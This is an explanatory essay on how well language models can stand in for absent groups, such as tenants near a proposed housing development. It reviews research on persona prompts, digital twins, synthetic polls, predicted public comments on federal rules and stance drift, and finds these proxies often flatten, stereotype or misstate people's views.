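Here θ is what the person wants, α is how much they reveal, and the weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as they reveal more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person tries to keep the decision close to their own θ, but revealing information carries a penalty c(α).

People whose wishes are close to the default say nothing, because it already serves them well enough. Nobody reveals everything, partly because the model assumes that full disclosure has an infinite cost. How much the others reveal depends on whether they agree. With the functions that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α), and a default of 0, two people who want +3 and −3 each reveal 89%, because each has to counter the other. If both want +3, each relies on the other and reveals only 67%, so the decision comes out at 2 instead of the 3 they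 both wanted.

Four residents who agree about light might leave the writing to one of them, and the proxy would understate how much people on the street care. Residents could equally stay silent because they like the default.

The model covers withholding but not lying. Its averaging rule would also reward exaggeration, because someone who wants 3 and expects the representative to pull the claim toward 0 has a reason to ask for 5. Taking the median of the claims would weaken that incentive. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that under a median rule, nobody can gain by misstating their ideal point if each person has a single ideal point and prefers options closer to it. A builder can also note which documents people wrote after they learned that a model would read them.

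### Tests of reading opinion from documents

The fairest way to judge these problems is to infer opinions from documents and compare them with what people say when asked. In an early test, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words. They trained each copy on a week of coronavirus news from a single outlet, such as Fox News or the *New York Times*. They then turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the model's probability for each answer with the share of that outlet's audience who chose it.

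The correlation was 0.46 for attitudes to COVID-19 in spring 2020, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news, and the fit was better for audiences that followed the news closely. The predictions also depended on when the articles were published. Across models trained on successive weeks of the *New York Times*, the predicted share of its readers who considered the virus a minor threat fell from about 45% in late January to about 25% within a few months, which matched the surveys.

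The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with a correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the country had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own situation had changed. News seems to be informative about opinions that people form from news, but says very little about their own lives. At the depot, news might help to predict views on the city's housing shortage, but not whether a particular resident struggles with stairs. Chu and colleagues warn that their results do not mean models can replace surveys.

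A later paper, *Debiasing International Attitudes* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had 50 simulated Americans choose and read five articles about China for each year from 2005 to 2025, and compared their attitudes with Pew Research Center surveys. The simulated readers became far more negative than real Americans. With GPT-4o, the average error was 28.9%, but it fell to 14.3% when a second model criticised each article before the reader reacted to it. Removing loaded language from the articles helped less, so the tone of the reporting was only part of the problem. The criticism may have helped because people do question what they read, or merely because it offset a consistently negative bias. The simulated readers also had to read some news about China every year, whereas real people skip most of it.

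Leaving out documents doesn't solve the problem, because the answers then depend on the model's own tendencies. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, simulated 1,000 residents of a Texas county near a planned data centre, using census data and a description of the project but nothing written by residents. The share of simulated residents who expected positive economic effects was 91% with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 20% with GPT-5, so a developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing the model.

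The study by Batzdorfer and Santagiustina comes closest to what the builder of a stand-in does, because it compares each stakeholder's text with the same stakeholder's survey answers. A language model rated how much concern each text showed about safety, rights and explainability, and its ratings correlated with the answers at 0.03, 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. Yet the ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs, so consistency between runs is little evidence that a proxy is right.

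Part of the mismatch comes from the questions. The prompt asked whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the stakeholder was, and almost everyone who mentioned safety counted as concerned. A better prompt might raise the correlations. Builders of stand-ins make the same mistake when they judge how much parking matters to a letter's writer by how much of the letter is about parking.

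### A source log

Most of these errors are easier to catch if the builder records where each document came from before giving it to a model. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does part of this automatically and is already in use on more than ten renewable energy projects. For each paragraph, the tool records whether a stakeholder wrote the document, spoke the words in a debate or is only mentioned in the text. It treats people's own speech as more valuable than mentions of them.

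A *source log* needs five facts about each document: its author, the author's relation to the group, the date, the intended audience and the purpose. The planner's log might begin like this:

| Document | Author | Relation to the neighbours | Date | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for two storeys | Resident aged 74 | Text by one neighbour | April | Council | Limit the height |
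| News report on the depot | Local reporter | Text about neighbours, with two short quotes | May | Newspaper readers | Report a dispute |
| Minutes of the public meeting | Council clerk | Neighbours' speech in the clerk's summary | May | Councillors | Keep an official record |
| None found | Tenants next door | No text by them | – | – | – |

The log should start from the list of affected people, because a log that starts from the folder of documents would omit any group that wrote none of them. The builder can then look for text by each group, including text its members wrote for other reasons. Tenants who never write to a planning department, for example, may have complained to their landlord about noise or signed a petition to keep the bus stop.

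The builder should count views by author rather than by document, so that one resident's five letters count once and copies of a template aren't treated as independent opinions. If the proxy uses retrieval, the builder should put each passage in the prompt with its row of the log. Fine-tuning on the same documents would lose the link between each passage and its row.

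## How models misportray and flatten groups

The tenants next door to the depot wrote nothing, so their row in the planner's log is empty. The planner could still tell a model to answer as a tenant, and the model would produce a fluent paragraph about rent and noise. That paragraph would rest on the model's training text, which has no source log. Such answers often describe tenants as outsiders see them, and they often stay nearly the same on every run, as if all tenants agreed.

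### Whose picture an identity prompt calls up

A persona prompt that names a group steers a model toward text that mentions the group, and outsiders can write most of that text even if each of them rarely mentions the group. Suppose members of a group write 2% of all documents and name the group in 2% of those, while everyone else writes the other 98% and names the group in only 0.1%. Members mention the group 20 times as often as outsiders, yet outsiders write 71% of the documents that name it (0.98 × 0.001 of all documents, against 0.02 × 0.02 for members). This is the same calculation as for the letters to the council, with "names the group" in place of "writes a letter".

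Even those documents that group members wrote are unusual, because people who mention their identity are often writing about it. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore learn to write about blindness, whatever the question is. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it brought up not being able to fully see "the images of crowds at the border".

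To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members, who spoke for themselves, and from outsiders, who imitated a member. They also told four models to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity, and collected 100 answers from each model. The study was published in 2025, but its models date from summer 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

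The researchers removed words that named the identity, then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. For every model answer, they measured the distance to the closest member's answer and to the closest imitation. If the imitations were reliably closer, the model sounded more like an outsider than a member. They also used five other measures, since reasonable measures of similarity can disagree. With six measures and four models, they made 24 comparisons for each identity on a question about what life is like for that group, and 48 on a pair of political questions.

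The table gives the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Identity | What life is like for the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to the imitations in more than half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, which leaves the subject to others. The situation is different for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others often discuss in public.

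The political results are weaker than the headline suggests, especially because the researchers picked the topics on which the groups were likely to differ most. The models may also resemble the outsiders because both were acting a part, while the members were simply answering, and anyone who acts a part may exaggerate the traits that define it. A council that read the results would be misled under either explanation, but better training data would fix the problem only if the data caused it.

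The effect disappeared in annotation tasks, where participants and models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote it in a more positive tone. Identity made very little difference to anyone's answers, so there was little to misportray. Wang and colleagues accept that models may be permissible for some of this work, such as labelling a dataset that would cost too much to label by hand. But a good score on such a task is no evidence that the model can represent a group on questions where identity does affect the answers.

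Identifying a persona by name instead of by a group label is a partial remedy. Authors' names often appear beside their text, so a name may lead a model to text written by a group rather than about it. Wang and colleagues tried two names for each combination of Black or White and man or woman, for example "Darnell Pierre" instead of "Black man". The names usually brought the Black personas closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way, and Llama-2's Black men were an exception. Names helped less with the White personas. They also can't help with groups that a name doesn't reveal, such as tenants, or non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the two groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

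### Why typical answers crowd out the others

The second error, flattening, is giving a narrower range of answers for a group than its members give. All four models in the study did this on every question and on nearly every measure of variety. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were especially flat, and tended to use only three of the five possible ratings across 100 answers. In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants' answers varied more, and included one from a transmasculine person who uses "both he/him and they/them pronouns".

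Wang and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. Pretraining penalizes the model by −ln q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these penalties is the *cross-entropy loss*. The researchers argue that this loss rewards likelier text, so the model drifts toward what most members of a group would say and loses differences such as those between Black women and White women.

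That argument is incomplete, because cross-entropy also penalises overconfidence. If 70% of tenants' texts go on to mention rent and 30% mention noise, a model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 0.61. A model that predicts 99% rent and 1% noise has a loss of 1.39. A perfect predictor would therefore keep the full range of answers.

Text from small subgroups contributes little to a model's total training loss, so learning it well lowers that loss only slightly. Later training can narrow the range of the model's answers much further. If developers reward a model for answers that raters like, its expected reward is Σ q(x)r(x), where q(x) is the probability that it gives answer x and r(x) is that answer's rating. Always giving the top-rated answer maximises this reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of training made the GPT models' answers so flat. It can't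 be the whole explanation, though, because Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flatter than people's, and its makers had removed the moralising examples from its training data.

Users can widen the range of a model's answers by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature T, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 keeps the learned probabilities, and a temperature near 0 makes the model choose the most likely token nearly every time. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4, it produced nonsense. The nonsense contained more unusual word combinations than people's answers did, but it still varied less on the other three measures. One would expect this because temperature acts on every token, so a setting high enough to make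 a rare opinion likely also makes wrong words likely.

Someone who only wants a long list of possible objections to the flats doesn't need a demographic label. Wang and colleagues compared demographic personas with alternatives for brainstorming, including star signs and short, random invented biographies. Every model could produce its widest range of ideas without race, gender or age, and the biographies usually worked best. They also avoid the caricature that labels can produce. GPT-4 began some answers with "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

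### How flat groups end up too far apart

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared AI-generated survey data with its own polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, although one might expect models that make people within a group more alike to make different groups more alike as well. The synthetic respondents also made some answers look nearly universal. The broader report on the experiment, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

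The two patterns can have the same cause. Suppose a model learns the true share p of a group that favours something, but then leans toward the likelier answer, as it would at a low temperature. Its simulated share is

p′ = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k = 1 changes nothing and a larger k means a stronger lean. The next table uses k = 3 and a street with equal numbers of tenants and homeowners.

| Proposal | Answers | Tenants in favour | Homeowners in favour | Gap | Whole street |
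|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four storeys | Real | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Four storeys | Simulated | 77% | 23% | 54 points | 50% |
| New crossing | Real | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 85% |
| New crossing | Simulated | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 points | 99% |

Each group becomes more uniform on both proposals. The gap between the groups grows when opinion is fairly evenly divided and shrinks when nearly everyone agrees. For the four-storey proposal, the figure for the whole street stays exactly right, so a planner who checked only that figure would miss that the simulation had nearly tripled the gap between the groups.

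Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven subjects, including health, crime and employment. The models compressed the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. They also rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Leaning toward the likelier answer cannot explain these last two findings, so the models must also have had some of the underlying associations wrong.

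In that study, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. So if the planner had a good survey of the whole street, assuming that tenants hold the street's average view would probably be more accurate than asking a model to speak as a tenant.

Ratto also found that on some questions the models erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Tenants might well share the homeowners' politics but have a very different experience of damp or of losing the bus stop. A stand-in at the depot could easily give them different politics and similar experiences.

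### Differences that models invent

A planner can ask a model for the tenants' view in two ways, and the wording can matter a great deal. The planner can have the model answer in character ("You are a tenant. What do you think?") or ask it for a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe ("What would tenants think?").

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used abstract art and inkblots because these images have no established meaning for any social group. They asked 300 people what they saw in the images. For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of each group would see. The pairs included Republicans and Democrats, introverts and extroverts, and morning and night people. Two models, GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2,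 did both tasks.

The researchers then had a model classify each word list by the group it came from, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 49% of the time on lists that real Republicans and Democrats wrote about their own impressions, so it could find no difference between them. It was right 65% of the time on people's predictions of what the two parties would see. On GPT-4o mini's lists, it was right 51% of the time when GPT-4o mini answered in character and 90% of the time when GPT-4o mini predicted the groups' answers. GPT-4o mini's predictions for introverts and extroverts were so stereotyped that the classifier identified 99.9% of them.

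GPT-4o mini was also the classifier for these figures, and it might detect its own stereotypes more easily than people's. But when Llama was the classifier, GPT-4o mini's predictions about the parties were still identifiable 84% of the time, compared with 57% for the human predictions.

People exaggerated too, but their predictions moderately amplified tendencies in the real answers and kept much of the variety. The models' predictions matched neither the real answers nor the answers the same models generated in character. Zhao and colleagues call this *stereotype hallucination*, and it persisted after they fine-tuned models on participants' real answers.

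Both models are small and fairly old, and few decisions depend on inkblots. The choice of images is still relevant to local planning, because there is also not much text about how each group sees a new proposal for one street. A builder can ask the model both to predict each group's views and to answer in character. If tenants and homeowners differ sharply in the predictions but hardly at all in the in-character answers, the difference may well be a stereotype. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, since the in-character answers for introverts and extroverts were already too distinct.

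### How personas respond to new information

Some claims about absent people concern what they would think after learning more, as with the resident who has not yet seen the shadow study. A proxy then has to get right both the person's opinion and how it would change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, checked this against America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered US voters deliberated on five policy areas. The voters answered the same questions before and after the event, and received balanced briefing materials in between.

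The researchers gave each model 13 traits of a real voter, such as party, age and income. The model answered the questions as that voter, then again with the briefing in its prompt but not its earlier answers. Five of the questions asked about supporters of the other party, for example whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows how far the answers moved on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number means more hostility.

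| Respondents | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Human voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The human voters became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Personas from three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek's hardly moved. Depending on the model, a planner trying to predict the effect of the shadow study could get a prediction that it would anger the neighbours, win them over or make no difference.

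Wali and Tayyab think the models conform to their own stereotype of the persona rather than reasoning from the briefing. Their evidence is that GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared when they replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Its personas became 0.75 points less hostile, exactly as Gemini's did, so the policy content did seem to trigger the hostility. But the irrelevant articles also moved the personas more than three times as far as a real deliberation moved people, so some of the change must come from having extra text in the prompt. Anyone who simulates the effect of a document should therefore run the same simulation with an irrelevant one.

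The comparison is imperfect because the voters met and talked, while the models in the main test only read. Adding simulated peers' answers did give results consistent with the main findings. Three of the models played only 100 voters each, and 13 traits may leave out much of what makes a person easy or hard to persuade. Wali and Tayyab trust the direction of the changes more than the size of the overshoot.

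### Twins built from detailed records

These personas all have short descriptions, so a natural response is to give the model far more information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this at Columbia University in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built each digital twin from one person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, about 128,000 characters of text. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, with both the real people and their twins, and registered the studies' 164 outcomes in advance.

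The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. This sounds high, but it depends on the definition of accuracy, which is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

On a scale from 0 to 10, an accuracy of 74.8% means that the twin's answers are off by about 2.5 points on average. Random guessing was 62.9% accurate, or off by 3.7 points. When the same people answered an earlier set of questions twice, their second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. Twins built from 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those built from the full record.

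The detailed record did help tell people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but averaged only 0.20. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

A twin can have high accuracy even when its correlation with people's real answers is low. On one outcome, a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, replacing demographic facts with the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. If most people give similar answers, a twin can come close to everyone's answer without capturing how individuals differ. A builder therefore has to score separately how well the twin predicts the average answer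 and how well it predicts each person's departure from that average.

The twins' answers were also flattened, varying less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. More detail increased the spread but did not improve the estimate of the average, which was off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as surveying ten randomly chosen people. For a planner, surveying ten residents would probably be cheaper than collecting 500 answers from each resident.

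The twins did better on social questions and personality than on politics. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were not moderate. Ratto also found that persona prompts are less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of these people are also less likely to write to a council or speak at a meeting. A proxy may therefore be least reliable for the people who left the fewest documents, for whom it would have been most useful.

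### Where simulated groups do well

Despite these results, models know a good deal about public opinion. In an early study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to US election surveys. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of this research, the model's simulated presidential votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the respondents' real votes in three elections. The model also came close to reproducing the relationships between the survey's variables. Americans' votes are easier to predict because they closely follow party, but a model still needs real knowledge of American politics to predict them.

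Models can sometimes apply such knowledge to events their training text doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues cite Kozlowski and colleagues, who argue that models trained on pre-pandemic text could predict how Republicans and Democrats would respond to COVID-19 measures on Twitter. The inkblot study is consistent with this, because people have long written about partisan reactions to government rules but not about partisan reactions to inkblots.

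Detailed records have also produced better results than the Columbia averages suggest. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 1,000 people in which twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people's own repeated answers did. The model may have seen that survey in training, whereas many of the Columbia studies were new. To match even the Columbia twins' low correlation with a conventional machine-learning method, a researcher would first have to run the study on about 180 people.

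The survey firm Verasight sells data from human respondents, so it has an interest in finding that synthetic ones fail. Nevertheless, its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but it failed in systematic ways on almost everything else and in the results for separate groups. As in the four-storey example, an accurate overall figure doesn't guarantee accurate figures for the groups within it.

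These successes mostly concern well-documented subjects, and they often depend on one trait, such as party, that predicts most of the answer. A builder could reasonably use a model to estimate how a country's voters divide on a familiar issue. But the tenants' view of forty flats on a bus depot is not well documented, and no single trait predicts most of it.

### Small groups and small changes in wording

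Accuracy tends to fall as the group gets smaller. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared several models with a real Verasight poll. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Some smaller groups had even larger errors. The models also almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. A persona that always has an opinion is a poor basis for a proxy that should sometimes abstain.

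A model also has to capture how people's traits relate to their opinions. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ChatGPT. According to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), the model could reproduce overall poll figures accurately, but not the links between respondents' traits and their opinions. It also did worse when the prompt left out party and ideology.

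Unusual combinations of traits are probably harder still, because the model has little text by people who have both traits. The street beside the depot includes a tenant who wants the flats built because they hope to buy one, and a homeowner whose business depended on the bus passengers. A prompt that names one trait would probably miss these people, and a prompt that names both may not produce a much better answer.

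Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. "A 58-year-old homeowner with two children" and "a parent of two, aged 58, who owns a home" describe the same person, so any consistent difference between the answers to the two prompts is error.

This error is easy to measure without asking anyone. The planner could describe the same tenant in ten ways, run each description many times, and record the share of answers that favour three storeys. If the share ranges from 40% to 60% depending on the wording, the model can't support a claim that most tenants are in favour. A narrow range would not show that the claim is true, because a model can repeat the same stereotype for every description. The planner should also save the exact prompts, the model's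 version and the date, so that anyone who doubts the answer can try to reproduce it.

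## What is lost when models restate policy positions

The planner can't check an imaginary tenant against the real tenants, because they wrote nothing. Four other households did write, so anyone can compare the assistant's version of their views with their letters. Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale with public policy, testing how well models predict what people will say about a proposal, pass along one person's position, and summarise hundreds of opinions.

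### Who comments on US federal rules

When the US Congress passes a law, it often leaves the details to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite anyone to send "data, views, or arguments", and answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. The agency keeps the proposal, the comments and its replies in a public file called a *docket*.

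*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, mostly during a 2017 fight over internet regulation that drew huge organised campaigns. The main analysis therefore uses about 8.3 million comments to other agencies. A language model sorted these by type of commenter and main concern.

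| Commenter | Comments | Most common concern |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.7 million | Environment (35%) |
| Advocacy groups | 287,000 | Environment (44%) |
| Industry | 164,000 | Costs and jobs (63%) |
| Expert organisations | 95,000 | Health (29%) |
| Government bodies | 50,000 | Environment (23%) |
| Labour unions | 5,500 | Safety (39%) |
| Law firms | 4,000 | Legal authority (67%) |

Unions sent fewer than one comment in a thousand, and individuals rarely raised safety. A summary that covered each concern in proportion to the number of comments raising it would hardly mention safety.

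Some comments do affect the rules. The researchers sampled comments about provisions that an agency added after its proposal, and found the commenter's wording in the final text for 26% of those comments. For comments about provisions that the agency revised, the figure was 11%.

Campaigns distort these files more than they distort a council's mail. One docket on national monuments contained about 98,000 nearly identical copies of a single comment. Spangher and colleagues counted each group of such copies once, so their tests measure whether a model covers the arguments people made, but not whether it reflects how popular each argument was.

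### Predicting comments from the proposal alone

The DOCKETBench benchmark uses 558 dockets in which people made 43,371 distinct claims. A model gets the provisions of a proposed rule but none of the comments, and lists the claims it predicts the public will make.

To compare the two lists, software finds the three real claims in the docket that are closest in meaning to each model claim. GPT-4o mini then labels each pair as the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing one. Only "same" counts as a match. Two scores follow:

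precision = model claims that match a real claim / all model claims

recall = real claims that a model claim matches / all real claims

Suppose a model predicts ten objections to the flats, and residents have raised five. If two of the predictions match residents' objections, precision is 20% (two of ten) and recall is 40% (two of five). GPT-5 mini's average scores were almost exactly the same. Five models were tested: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. With a plain prompt, their precision ranged from 18% for GPT-5 to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B.

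Most of the unmatched claims were on topic. Depending on the model, 55–63% of all its claims were about something real commenters had discussed but made a point that none of them had made. Another 8–17% had no counterpart in the real comments. An unmatched claim can still be a good objection, and someone who stayed silent might agree with it. It is also hard to say how low 20% is without knowing how often one real commenter repeats another's point. But a council that received the ten predicted objections could not tell which two the residents had made.

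The models were much better at matching how people argue and write. People in the same docket had also used 72–82% of the models' argumentative frames, such as an appeal to what Congress intended, and 65–80% of the models' stylistic habits. Part of this gap comes from the test, because frames are broad categories and the researchers compared each one with every group of frames in the docket, not just the nearest three. Still, a planner who judges a proxy by whether it sounds like a resident will probably trust it too much.

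All five models came out between July 2024 and August 2025, and the two GPT-5 models ran with low reasoning effort. Newer models may well do better. But these comments are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training and still not reproduced them.

### Missing opposition and invented experience

Spangher and colleagues also classified what each claim asked the agency to do and what kind of argument it used. They did this for GPT-5 mini with a plain prompt.

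| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a modification | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An official who relied on the model would prepare for requests to clarify definitions and extend deadlines, but nearly a third of real claims opposed the proposal. The models also spread their comments too evenly, covering 78–99% of the provisions in a docket, while people covered 46% and concentrated on a few of those.

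The prompt may be partly responsible. Its instructions to make concrete points about specific provisions and to mention requirements and thresholds favour amendments over a demand to drop the whole rule. Another possible cause, which Spangher and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that the legal language of a proposal steers the model toward text by lawyers and officials. If they are right, pasting a planning application into a prompt could make the simulated neighbours sound like planning consultants.

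When the researchers asked for full comments instead of lists of claims, the models included personal experience, but they made it up. In response to a proposal on renewable fuel, GPT-5 wrote as a "Midwestern small-business owner" with a delivery fleet, although nobody had given it a persona. GPT-5 mini, writing as an individual, described friends and cousins who had taken second jobs or left town. The models were following their prompts, which asked for comments like those of real members of the public. A proxy for the neighbours could just as easily invent a child with asthma, and councillors would probably remember that child longer than the parking figures.

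### Whose side the models take

For pairs in which a model claim and a real claim addressed the same point, Spangher and colleagues calculated how often the two agreed:

agreement = same / (same + opposing)

GPT-4o mini agreed with 68% of such claims from government bodies and 38% of those from labour unions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 47% and 26%. GPT-5 agreed most with industry, at 68%, and least with unions, at 61%, but this gap could be noise. Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with expert organisations. Real commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

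The models agree with union claims less often than with other groups' claims, but so do other commenters. In an appendix, the researchers report that real claims from other dockets at the same agency agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23–36% of the time. They conclude that the models reflect the views of the typical commenter, who doesn't share the unions' safety demands, although the paper's main text comes close to saying that the models are biased against unions. About half of the gap between unions and other groups comes from subject matter, because three quarters of union claims in the benchmark concern safety and the models agree less with safety claims from anyone.

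The measurement is also shaky. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with GPT-4o mini on 87% of them. But when four other models judged a larger sample, they confirmed only 18–33% of the "opposing" labels and called most of the rest "related". The formula depends heavily on the "opposing" label, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. However, two of the alternative judges reproduced the lower agreement with unions when the researchers ran them on all the pairs.

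A single run of the model also sometimes produced claims on both sides of an issue. This happened for 18% of the real claims labelled "same" or "opposing", and the figure was 33% for union claims. A planner who asks a model for the neighbours' likely views could get both a demand for more parking and an objection to it, and count each as a finding.

### What personas and retrieved facts change

The researchers tried an obvious remedy, telling the model whom to speak for. They ran each model seven times per docket, once for each type of commenter in the first table, and pooled the claims.

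| Model | Prompt | Claims per docket | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 26 | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Seven personas | 99 | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 47 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Seven personas | 151 | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plain | 52 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 | Seven personas | 166 | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 54 | 30.3% | 33.3% |
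| Llama 3.3 70B | Seven personas | 30 | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Recall rises a lot, but for the three GPT models this is mostly because the personas write three to four times as many claims. GPT-5 mini's precision stays at about one in five, so the number of claims per docket that match no real claim rises from about 38 to about 121. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, writes fewer claims and still covers more of the real ones.

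Personas did little to make the model's claims match those of the groups they represented. Claims by the union persona, for example, were hardly more likely than usual to match real union comments. The personas did change the position the model took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% when it wrote as an individual. A persona can therefore make the model argue for a different side without giving it the points that side would raise.

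Facts helped GPT-5 more than personas did. Spangher and colleagues extracted studies, statutes and figures from real comments in other dockets and added the three most relevant items to the prompt. GPT-5's precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, which fits their conclusion that the models lack information rather than instructions. But recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%, so the claims became more realistic while covering fewer of the points people made. GPT-5 mini gained less than two percentage points of precision and lost almost nine of recall.

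Retrieval also makes citations more trustworthy. Real claims cited a statute 15.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for plain model claims. Telling the model to argue from the law raised its rate to 85.8%, but the researchers think it probably invented many of those citations. With retrieved facts, the rate was 26.4%, and the evidence came from earlier comments that someone could look up. In the depot case, giving the model the bus timetable and the shadow study would probably help more than adding adjectives to the tenant's description.

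### How a single position drifts

A model can change someone's position even when it has been told what that position is. A resident may now ask a chatbot to write a letter to the council, and the council may ask another chatbot what the letter says, so the position could change at either step.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested this chain on 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument of up to 100 words. In a second call, the same model, with no memory of the first, read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of proposition and stance. The *stance preservation rate* is the average share of runs that end with the original stance. Random guessing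 would give 20%.

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine models, at 68.6%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4, the newest, scored 59.3%. The others, several of which are small or old, were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3n and a Qwen3 model. The average doesn't show the large difference between results for strong and moderate views, which can be seen in GPT-5.4's results.

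| Original stance | Default prompts | Reflection and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Average | 59.3% | 77.5% |

When GPT-5.4 misstated a moderate stance, it nearly always made it stronger. For eight of the nine models, the stance preserved least often was either "agree" or "disagree". If three residents mildly dislike the flats and one hates them, a council could read that all four hate them.

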